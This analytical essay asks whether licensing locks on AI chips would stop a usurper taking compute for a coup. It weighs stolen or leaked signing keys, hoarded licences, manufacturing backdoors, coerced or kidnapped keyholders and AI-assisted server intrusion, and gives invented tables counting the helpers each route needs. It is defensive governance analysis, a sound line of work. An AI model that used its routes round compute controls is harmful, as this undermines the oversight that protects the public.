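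An expiry date is useful only if the device that checks the signature enforces it. Both certificates had expired, but Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* reports that they could still make malicious programs look genuine. A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* said that Windows would still install drivers signed with them, and that Microsoft should soon add them to its revocation list.

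The thieves also demanded that Nvidia release new firmware removing the mining limit from a whole series of cards, according to the security company Venafi. They would hardly have needed to ask if they could sign firmware themselves, so they probably had not stolen the firmware key. The demand suggests that attackers could also seize a firmware key by blackmailing the company into using it, which would make the company a coerced keyholder rather than a recruit.

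### Licences that are still valid

A usurper may already have all the licences he needs. If chips renew at different times, they will on average be halfway through their licences on the day the regulator stops signing. That leaves more than three days with Petrie's example licence of 6.8 days, and nine with an 18-day licence. Plotters who choose the date can start just after a renewal and have nearly the whole period.

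They could also save licences in advance. If the regulator sent out a quarter's worth of weekly licences at once, the chips could run for about thirteen weeks after it stopped signing. The signed usage reports that Petrie proposes would make hoarding harder, but only if the regulator checks them before sending more licences. In the off-switch design, an owner could build up a large allowance if the authoriser signed requests too freely, but would then have to keep the chips switched on to preserve it.

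Nobody has to help the usurper willingly in any of these cases. The officials who signed the licences thought they were approving an ordinary data centre, and at the time they may have been right. A usurper could also use older chips sold without a lock, which would still be plentiful in the first years of a licensing law.

### Breaking into the chips

The main attacker in Petrie's off-switch paper is a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars, considerable hardware expertise and no government behind it. A more ambitious aim is to resist a state that has the chips and doesn't mind being seen trying to unlock them. In both cases the aim is to protect 10,000 or more chips.

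The number of chips matters because each would need much the same work again, block by block. If a skilled team could unlock one chip a week, a rate chosen only for illustration, ten thousand chips would take that team 192 years, or keep 192 teams busy for a year. A billion dollars would pay for $100,000 of work on each chip, so money might not be the main difficulty. It would be harder to find nearly two hundred teams of specialists willing to do the work in secret. A usurper who chose this route would again depend on many people, any of whom could refuse or talk.

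Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, agrees that attacks on individual chips don't scale, because even a state with its own laboratories could not plausibly edit thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari is less confident in the blocks, since Petrie's 40,000 transistors per block look too few to include the protections found in smartcards and payment terminals.

A licence in the firmware of today's chips would be easier to attack. Ansari quotes a RAND report that found that the security features of Nvidia's H100 "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed them for cloud computing, to keep customers from interfering with one another rather than to stop the chip's owner. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into the protected areas of Intel's processors, which were meant to keep data safe even from the machine's owner.

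A flaw that works on every chip would be much more dangerous. Ansari considers the most serious threat from a state to be a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would have it. Inserting one would probably require willing help from inside a design company or factory, long before the usurper needed the chips.

Inspectors could look for such a backdoor by testing a random sample of devices. If they test one device in a thousand, their chance of catching at least one of n altered devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate that this chance is 63% for 1,000 altered devices and 99.995% for 10,000. Both figures assume that the inspectors recognise an altered device when they test it, which is hard if the alteration is subtle.

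Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, as in nuclear safeguards. That standard suits a treaty, because a government that cheats has to face the other governments afterwards. It gives less protection against someone who expects to control the inspectors within a week. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes attackers who want to avoid discovery from those who are indifferent to it. A plotter wants to avoid discovery until the coup begins. After that he no longer cares, but he may not have time to unlock thousands of chips. Even Ukraine, which had a missile industry and no need to hide, was thought to need months to get past the locks on its warheads.

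### When the usurper controls the licensor

Only someone who can't get a licence needs to make all this effort. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which proposes chips that can slow an AI system down, notes that earlier proposals concentrate on people who are not authorised to have the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume the cheats will be well-resourced states. These are reasonable choices for export controls and treaties, but they leave out the person who runs the licensing system.

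The head of an AI company might have ten thousand licensed chips for the company's ordinary business. A simple on/off licence doesn't limit what the chips work on, so he could use them to plan a coup without breaking any lock. The regulator could refuse the next renewal, but it would first have to find out. The company's own engineers are the people most likely to notice, so their willingness to speak up could matter more than the regulator's quorum, even though none of them holds a key.

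A head of government may be able to have licences issued on request, with the keys, firmware and chips all working as designed. Officials might receive what looks like a routine application for a government data centre, backed by a minister. If they objected, the head of government could replace them, as the US Treasury secretary replaced the official who resisted giving new staff access to the payment systems.

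The table compares what different people would still need in order to run the chips.

| Who wants to run the chips | What they already have | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| A smuggler or thief | Unlicensed chips | A stolen key, a false application or a way into the chips |
| The head of an AI company | Chips with current licences | Staff who stay silent, and renewals if the work takes long |
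| The head of a chip manufacturer | Authority over the firmware key | Chips that depend on firmware, and staff who will sign the altered version |
| A general | Soldiers who can occupy the data centre | Renewals, by theft or by coercing officials |
| The head of the licensing government | Authority over the regulator | Officials who go along, or time to replace them |

### Refusing licences to opponents

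Control of the regulator would also let a usurper switch off other people's chips. Suppose opponents of a coup, among them a provincial government, a university and a rival AI company, run forty data centres. If the chips had no locks, the usurper would have to send in police or soldiers, some of whom might refuse to go. With licences, somebody at the regulator, perhaps without knowing why, could take the forty sites off the renewal list, and their chips would stop within a week or so.

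Chip licences could therefore make a usurper less dependent on other people, even though requiring several keyholders is supposed to do the opposite. Even the threat of withholding a licence might be enough, because a cloud company that would lose its business without next week's licence has a strong reason to drop a customer the government dislikes.

The usurper could easily find an official reason to refuse a licence renewal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which presents licensing as a way to pause dangerous AI development, would let authorities refuse renewal because of current risks, the user's legal status or a link to "a disallowed actor". An honest regulator could use these grounds against a terrorist group, but after a coup the new government would decide who counts as disallowed.

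The developers of flexHEG, the design that includes the guarantee processor, have warned about this themselves. Petrie and colleagues write that whoever sets the rules can "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices". Aarne and Petrie write that a global system for controlling computing "would have significant potential for abuse in many ways", and that licences from a national government would give that government "substantially more power over individual users".

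They also warn that one state might secretly find a way around the rules and then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw. If the update needed its signature, that state could remain the only one not bound by the rules.

Aarne and Petrie reply that governments are unlikely to adopt such a system unless they believe AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and would then probably impose some kind of control anyway. That may be true, but the kind of control matters. Inspectors, police and judges can refuse an order, and a renewal list needs far fewer people who could refuse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is more cautious, saying that remote enforcement may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

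### The comparison with the Clipper chip

Critics have compared these proposals with the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s for telecommunications equipment. The chip encrypted conversations but had a built-in way for government agencies to listen in once they had established legal authority. Researchers found weaknesses in it, many people objected to the surveillance, and it never came into wide use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* concludes that any plan to monitor AI chips needs strong protection against government abuse. It also warns that the monitoring agency would become a target, because an attacker who broke into its systems could disrupt legitimate work.

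Nvidia goes further and rejects kill switches altogether. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls them single points of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compares them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. David Reber Jr., its chief security officer, published this in August 2025, shortly after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to take a firm line, though this doesn't make its argument about single points of failure wrong.

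The Clipper chip gave the government a way to listen to calls, whereas a plain chip licence can stop the owner's work but reveals little about it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that controls on AI chips could, at worst, let a government watch all the computing done on them. The warning applies more to a guarantee processor, which has access to the data going in and out of the chip, than to a meter that counts clock cycles. But a misused licence could cause more disruption than a misused Clipper chip, because a hospital's AI chips would stop, whereas a tapped telephone would have kept working.

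### A licensor outside the usurper's control

Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could accept a licence from any one of several major states. No single government could then switch off its opponents' chips. If five states could issue licences, people resisting a coup in one of them could apply to the other four. But this rule would not stop the usurper from running his own chips, because a licence from his own government would be enough.

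Chips could instead require a licence signed by all five governments. The usurper would then need four foreign regulators to approve his renewals, and he could not dismiss their officials. He would have to persuade or deceive them, or use their keys without permission, before his current licences ran out. But he could also stop everyone else's chips by withholding his own government's signature. Requiring signatures from any three of the five would prevent a single government from renewing its own licences alone or blocking everyone else's.

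A foreign licensor would help only if it learned of the coup before the next renewal and was willing to refuse to renew the licence. Governments may also be reluctant to let foreigners decide whether their data centres run. Ansari thinks many states would not accept one country being able to disable their chips, and notes that nobody has prototyped a system in which several parties must approve a training run.

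Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose moving the decision to the people an AI agent affects. Supporters and objectors would contribute units of a special currency, and if the supporters won by a large enough margin, the agent would receive a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. To limit the influence of wealth, the system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each would count for (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while a single objector who gives 36 units would count for 36.

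A usurper would find it harder to replace a large group of voters than five officials. But in this proposal, an agent also needs a separate safety certificate to get any computing, however many people support it. A usurper who controlled the certifier could therefore still shut down his opponents' agents. Chandra and colleagues also exclude agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, so voters would have no say over the systems most useful for a coup.

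If the chip manufacturer is in the usurper's country and the licence check is in the firmware, he could order the company to sign a version that no longer requires foreign signatures, much as the US government tried to make Apple sign software for a locked iPhone. His chips would then keep running even if foreign regulators refused every renewal.

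## Designs that raise the number of people needed, with a worked count

Designers could require the other states to sign new firmware as well as licences, so that a head of government couldn't use new firmware to remove the need for foreign signatures. But then any one of those states could block repairs, and in some designs it could stop everyone's chips.

### Vetoes and votes

Aarne and Petrie describe a guarantee processor that accepts a firmware update only if every designated "approver" has signed it. The approvers would be major states or groups of states, and the factory would install their public keys when assembling the device. A usurper who governed one of three such states could order a manufacturer to write new firmware, but the chips would reject it without the other two signatures.

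Each approver has a veto, which makes it hard for any government to write rules in its own interest. The veto also slows useful changes, because even the state least worried about the danger must consent to a new restriction. Adding approvers gives more protection against abuse but makes the delays worse. Smaller states might refuse to join a system run by the large ones, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as one approver.

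The alternative is a k-of-n vote, which a single objector can't block but which lets a majority act against a minority. For example, the majority could slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses, perhaps to make that state share its technology. If there are nine votes and a change needs six, blocking it takes four, so a state with three can be outvoted. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block, which would bring the veto back. States could also divide their votes among several representatives, but each government would be tempted to make its representatives vote the same way.

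The chip cannot check whether each key belongs to a different person. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sketches a short program for counting approvals. The program ignores a second signature from the same signer, but it identifies signers only by their keys, so it would count three approvals from one minister who controlled three keys.

An update can also change who approves later updates. A usurper who got enough signatures once, perhaps by hiding the change in a routine repair, could replace the list of signers with one containing only his own officials. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a small majority for adjusting a number within a fixed range and a supermajority for altering the whole system. Changing the list of signers is an obvious candidate for the highest threshold.

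Deadlock can happen by accident. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members study schemes like these, held an online election with three trustees. All three had to help decrypt the result, so that no two could collude. One trustee lost his key, and the association had to void the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025). It planned to rerun the election with a 2-of-3 rule, which survives one lost key but allows two trustees to collude. The association could hold another election, but nobody can rewire a chip that is already in use.

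Ansari rates shared control of training runs as "speculative", the lowest of four grades. Open questions include who selects the signatories and what happens when one doesn't respond. These matter a good deal if someone tries to usurp control, because anyone who can replace a signatory for not responding can probably also replace one for refusing.

### Rules that expire

In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, chips would lock unless their owners installed a new firmware update about every three months, and perhaps every month at first, when the firmware would probably have more bugs. This blocks a seizure that needs no key, in which someone finds a flaw in the current firmware and never installs the fix.

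It also makes the veto much more powerful. If three states must sign every update and can't agree on one, the chips in all three countries lock within three months. A state could demand concessions in return for its signature. A usurper who had just taken over one of the three governments could demand that the other two recognise him. A state that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips could do even more damage by refusing to sign, because only the other states' chips would stop.

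Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring fewer approvers to prolong the existing rules than to change them. If one approver is enough, no state can threaten the others by withholding its approval. But then a usurper who governs any approving state can keep his chips running on the current rules indefinitely. A state could also sign a stricter update in public while secretly prolonging the old rules for its own data centres. If prolonging takes a majority of three states, the usurper needs approval from at least one of the two foreign governments, but any two states can then threaten the third by withholding theirs.

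Two measures could partly remedy secret prolonging. Each state could keep its signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Chips could also report which version they are running, but a state might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit.

An extension of the rules is a signed file that any chip with the right firmware would accept. If two states issued one to keep their hospitals' chips running, the usurper's chips would keep running too once he had a copy. To cut off only the usurper, the other states would need licences that name individual chips.

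### A minimum that nobody can withdraw

The danger that a captured regulator will switch off its opponents' chips needs a different remedy. Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset", a set of uses that a chip always permits, even after its licence or rules have expired. They compare it to a bill of rights.

The baseline could allow any work on a small cluster of chips, as long as its outside connection is too slow for it to join a larger cluster. It could also allow specific tasks that the authorities had signed as safe, such as running a given AI model with its safeguards in place. If they signed most of the popular models, most chips that only run finished models might not need a licence. A usurper who controlled the regulator could then stop a university that opposed them from training new models, but couldn't switch off the approved model that its hospital uses. The baseline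 would also reduce the harm from a deadlock between states.

Other designs soften the penalty for an expired licence without defining permanent rights. Ansari cites a RAND scheme in which the chip falls back to 1% of its performance. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes that chips check in at regular intervals and that a missed check-in lead to restrictions rather than immediate shutdown. Under the 1% scheme, a hospital with 50 chips would have the computing power of half a chip, but an exemption for small clusters might let it carry on as before.

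A permanent permission is hard to correct. Petrie and Aarne point out that if somebody finds a security flaw in the baseline, nobody can repair it without the users' cooperation. An approved model may also turn out to be more dangerous than its signers thought.

The usurper gets the baseline too, so he could divide ten thousand chips into small clusters and run copies of an approved model on all of them. The clusters would struggle to train a new model together, but planning operations or forging documents needs little communication between copies, so preventing those uses would depend largely on the model's own safeguards. A generous baseline would therefore give him a way around the lock, while a very low one, as Petrie and Aarne say, would be almost the same as having none.

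Aarne and Petrie also consider a "ratchet", under which chips accept only updates that loosen the rules. This would prevent a usurper from imposing new restrictions on his opponents, but it would also prevent an honest authority from adding restrictions in response to a danger discovered later. It wouldn't stop a usurper who wanted looser rules for himself.

### Separate keys and public records

Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits what a thief or a saboteur can do with one key. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, drawn equally from five batches. A thief with one key could run 2,000 of them, and a saboteur who destroyed one key and its backups would permanently stop 2,000 instead of all 10,000.

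More keys also mean more chances to lose one. If each key has a 1% chance of being destroyed, the chance of losing at least one rises from 1% with one key to 4.9% with five, assuming the causes are unrelated. Under the same assumption, the chance of losing all five is one in ten billion. If all five keys are in the same module, however, one fire could destroy them all and one intruder could use them all.

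Vetoes make sabotage easier. If every licence needs the signatures of three states, destroying any one state's key would permanently stop every chip. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a saboteur would have to destroy two keys. Petrie's remedy, encrypted backups in several places, matters more in a system of vetoes than in one with a single regulator.

Public records can expose the use of stolen keys. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, describe a system in which many independent witnesses check and publicly log each statement that an authority signs. Recipients reject any statement the witnesses haven't also signed, so a thief with the authority's key, and even the keys of several witnesses, can't use them secretly. At DigiNotar, a false certificate for Google went unnoticed for seven weeks. If browsers had required a public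 entry for every certificate, Google could have searched the records for certificates issued in its name.

The recipient can check the combined signature offline, which suits chips in an isolated data centre. In a test, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in under two seconds. That is fast enough for a daily list of licences but too slow to sign 230,000 licences individually every second, so the authority would have to submit them in batches.

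A log would also help a state prove that it had not secretly licensed its own chips. Petrie and Aarne note that this is hard to show, since it would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key. If chips ignored unlogged licences, other states could read the log instead. But the log would reveal a good deal about who has how many chips, and licensing would stop if too many witnesses went offline. The log also wouldn't stop a usurper who doesn't mind being seen.

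### How to count the helpers

Each of these remedies raises the cost of some attacks and leaves others alone, so it is easy to add protection where a usurper wouldn't attack. One way to check is to list every route to working chips and count the willing helpers that the usurper would need on each, beyond the group he already has. Willing keyholders and hired kidnappers count, but people whom he deceives, threatens or commands don't. Since he can choose his route, the lock is worth only the smallest number:

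worth of the lock = min(recruitment, theft, coercion, command, …)

A design is rated by the route that needs the fewest people, so a lock that can be opened by either nine corrupt officials or one burglar counts as needing one person. The usurper can also combine methods, for example by commanding two keyholders and recruiting a third, and each combination counts as a separate route.

Suppose an invented country is choosing among four ways to approve chip licences:

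- **One official** approves them alone.
- **One agency** has five officials in the same office, and any three can approve.
- **Five institutions** of the same state have one official each, and any three can approve. They are the chip regulator, the defence ministry, the supreme court, the national auditor and the central bank.
- **Three states** must all approve, and each has an agency with five officials, of whom any three can sign for the state.

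Suppose also that the firmware is secure and that nobody has spare licences. Either weakness could reduce every number below to zero.

### The count for an outsider

The head of an AI company wants to run chips that the authority has refused to license. He has an AI system that can break into networks and four people willing to use force. It takes two people to hold an official captive at home and four to take over an office. These figures are invented, and both coercion columns depend heavily on them.

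| Arrangement | Recruitment alone | Remote theft | Coercion alone | Coercion and recruitment mixed | Command | Smallest if keys stay active | Smallest if officials sign by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not possible | 0 | 0 |
| One agency | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not possible | 0 | 0 |
| Five institutions | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Not possible | 0 | 1 |
| Three states | 9 | 0 | 8 | 6 | Not possible | 0 | 6 |

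If the authorities leave their keys active on connected servers, as DigiNotar did, the lock does not raise the number of people needed under any of the arrangements, because AI can break into the servers without recruiting anyone. The arrangements with five institutions or three states would require three break-ins instead of one, which gives the defenders more chances to notice.

The last column assumes that officials activate the keys only to sign and each check the request on a separate device. The outsider would then have to use force or persuasion. His four people can take over the agency's office, so the three officials there protect the chips no better than one would. Raising the rule to five of five would increase the recruitment figure to five, but the smallest number would still be zero.

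Separate institutions help because their officials work in different places. Holding three officials at home on the same night takes six people, two more than the outsider has. But his four people could hold two officials while he recruited the third, so he needs only one helper. Under the three-state rule, taking over all three offices takes twelve people, eight more than he has. He would need six helpers if his people took over one office and he recruited three officials in each of the other two states. He might still prefer to hire eight more people, since they are easier to find than corrupt officials. A gang that moved its captives to one house might also need fewer guards, and an outsider with twelve loyal followers wouldn't need any helpers. The counts of one and six helpers therefore depend as much on the size of his group as on the lock.

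### The count for a head of government

Suppose the usurper is the country's head of government. He can replace any official at the regulator or the defence ministry, but not at the court, the auditor or the central bank. The police will arrest people on his orders, and he has no power in the other two states. Where he can't get all the signatures by command or coercion, the table also shows how many people he must recruit to get the rest.

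| Arrangement | Recruitment alone | Remote theft | Coercion | Command | Smallest if keys stay active | Smallest if officials sign by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One agency | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five institutions | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three states | 9 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Under the five-institution rule, he commands two of the officials and needs one more. If he has to win that person over, he can approach the judge, the auditor and the banker in turn, and he fails only if all three refuse. If the police will arrest one of them and frighten that person into signing, he doesn't need to recruit any of the three. The chips' protection then depends on whether police officers, who hold no keys, are willing to arrest a supreme court judge.

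The three-state rule does much better. He can obtain his own state's signature, but would need three officials in each of the other two, six in total. That total depends on the rules for firmware and expiry as well as the number of signatures. If one state could extend the current permissions alone, as in one of the options above, the total would fall to zero.

A large number for recruitment can therefore be misleading, because recruitment is the route that a head of government is least likely to take. Chandra and colleagues argue that whoever holds the signing key "is the governance authority", and that who keeps it should be treated as a basic assumption of the system, not a technical detail. For the same reason, adding an official matters less than who can appoint that official and where the official's key is.

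### The chance that everyone stays silent

The count adds nothing for an official whom the usurper coerces, but each one might raise the alarm. Suppose each coerced official has an independent 20% chance of doing so in time. Each then has an 80% chance of staying silent, and the chance that all k officials stay silent is 0.8 to the power of k.

The chance of coercing all three officials is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. For five officials it is 33%, and for the nine in the three-state arrangement it is 13%. On these figures, even a usurper with enough kidnappers will probably fail if he has to coerce nine people.

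However, the officials' chances are probably not independent. The officials may share an office, a director or a security adviser, and the same gang will be threatening all of them. If the gang is careful with one family, it is likely to be careful with the others.

Suppose half of all gangs are careful, and each of their victims has a 5% chance of raising the alarm, while the other half are careless, and each of their victims has a 35% chance. The average is still 20%, but the chance of silence rises from 33% to 44% for five officials and from 13% to 33% for nine. In the extreme case, where either everyone raises the alarm or nobody does, the chance of silence is 80% however many officials there are.

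Real keyholders may also not know that anyone expects them to raise the alarm. Election designers have long divided decryption keys among "independent" trustees, but Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) report that this is hard in practice and that trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. An authority could make an alarm more likely by choosing people who don't know one another and rehearsing the alarm with them. Placing them in different countries would help more, since they would alert different police forces.

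### A takeover that ends before the licence does

These arrangements raise the number of people a usurper needs only if he has to renew his licences before his takeover is complete. If his chips have just received 90 days of licences and the takeover takes 30, nobody has to sign anything in that time, so none of the arrangements, including the one with three states, adds anyone to the count.

The foreign signatures would become useful later. On the 30th day the usurper would still have 60 days left, but after that the other two states could refuse to renew. By then he might govern a country whose data centres all depend on their consent, which would give them some influence over him. A purely national authority would have no such influence, because he would control most of it.

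With seven-day licences, he would have to renew at least four times during the 30 days. Each renewal would need new signatures and give somebody a chance to refuse or to notice that a keyholder was missing. Coercing officials would be much harder, since he would have to hold them for most of a month or recapture them every week.

Shorter licences make ordinary failures more damaging, though. Suppose a fire puts the regulator out of action for ten days. If licences last seven days, every chip stops before the regulator recovers. If they last 90 days and expire on staggered dates, about one chip in nine stops. If three states must all sign, a failure in any of them has this effect, so outages would be roughly three times as frequent.

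Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. A baseline that covers hospitals and other small users would limit the harm from an outage, making short licences for the largest data centres easier to accept. Frequent renewals also burden data centres that are kept offline for security. Petrie and Aarne suggest that these could use data diodes, which let data in but not out, to receive licences automatically without risking a leak.

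Regulators have a reason to keep licences shorter than the three months in Aarne and Petrie's example. Aarne and Petrie chose that length for distributing new rules, not for stopping coups.

### Whether it helps to force a usurper into the open

A lock that adds nobody to this count may still do some good. If a head of government has to arrest a judge to get a licence signed, he needs no recruit, but other people will find out. Foreign regulators can then withhold the next licence, army officers can refuse orders, and citizens can protest. The need to act openly might also deter an opportunist who would take power only if he could do it quietly.

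This is a serious argument, but it is stronger for some seizures than for others. Secret theft gives no warning unless something like a public log exposes it. An arrest does give warning, though officials might describe even the judge's arrest as a corruption case. A new appointment at the regulator may look like ordinary politics until the licences have been issued.

A warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it in time. Under the three-state rule, the other two states have an obvious response that needs no soldiers, because the usurper's chips will stop if those states do nothing. Foreign banks had a similar power over Libya's central bank in 2024. Under the five-institution rule, the people warned have to stop the usurper themselves, and they may be too late if his chips already control weapons or direct the police.

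Safeguards against false alarms would slow the response further. Chandra and colleagues want a decision to halt an AI system to begin with a pause and a review rather than an instant kill switch. That is fair to a wrongly accused operator, but a usurper could exploit the review if his chips kept running during it, so the pause would have to take effect first.

Publicity could also help the usurper. Plotters need most people to stay out of the way, and a quick, public arrest of a senior judge may convince onlookers that the usurper has already won. Whether they resist would depend on much besides the lock, including whether they expect others to join them.

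Forcing a seizure into the open seems worth some drawbacks, but it can't replace keyholders who are beyond the usurper's reach. Its value depends mostly on timing. A national lock that a head of government could open with a single arrest might still be useful if licences were so short that he had to make the arrest early, while other people could still stop him. If he already had 90 days of licences, he wouldn't have to arrest anyone, so there would be no warning.
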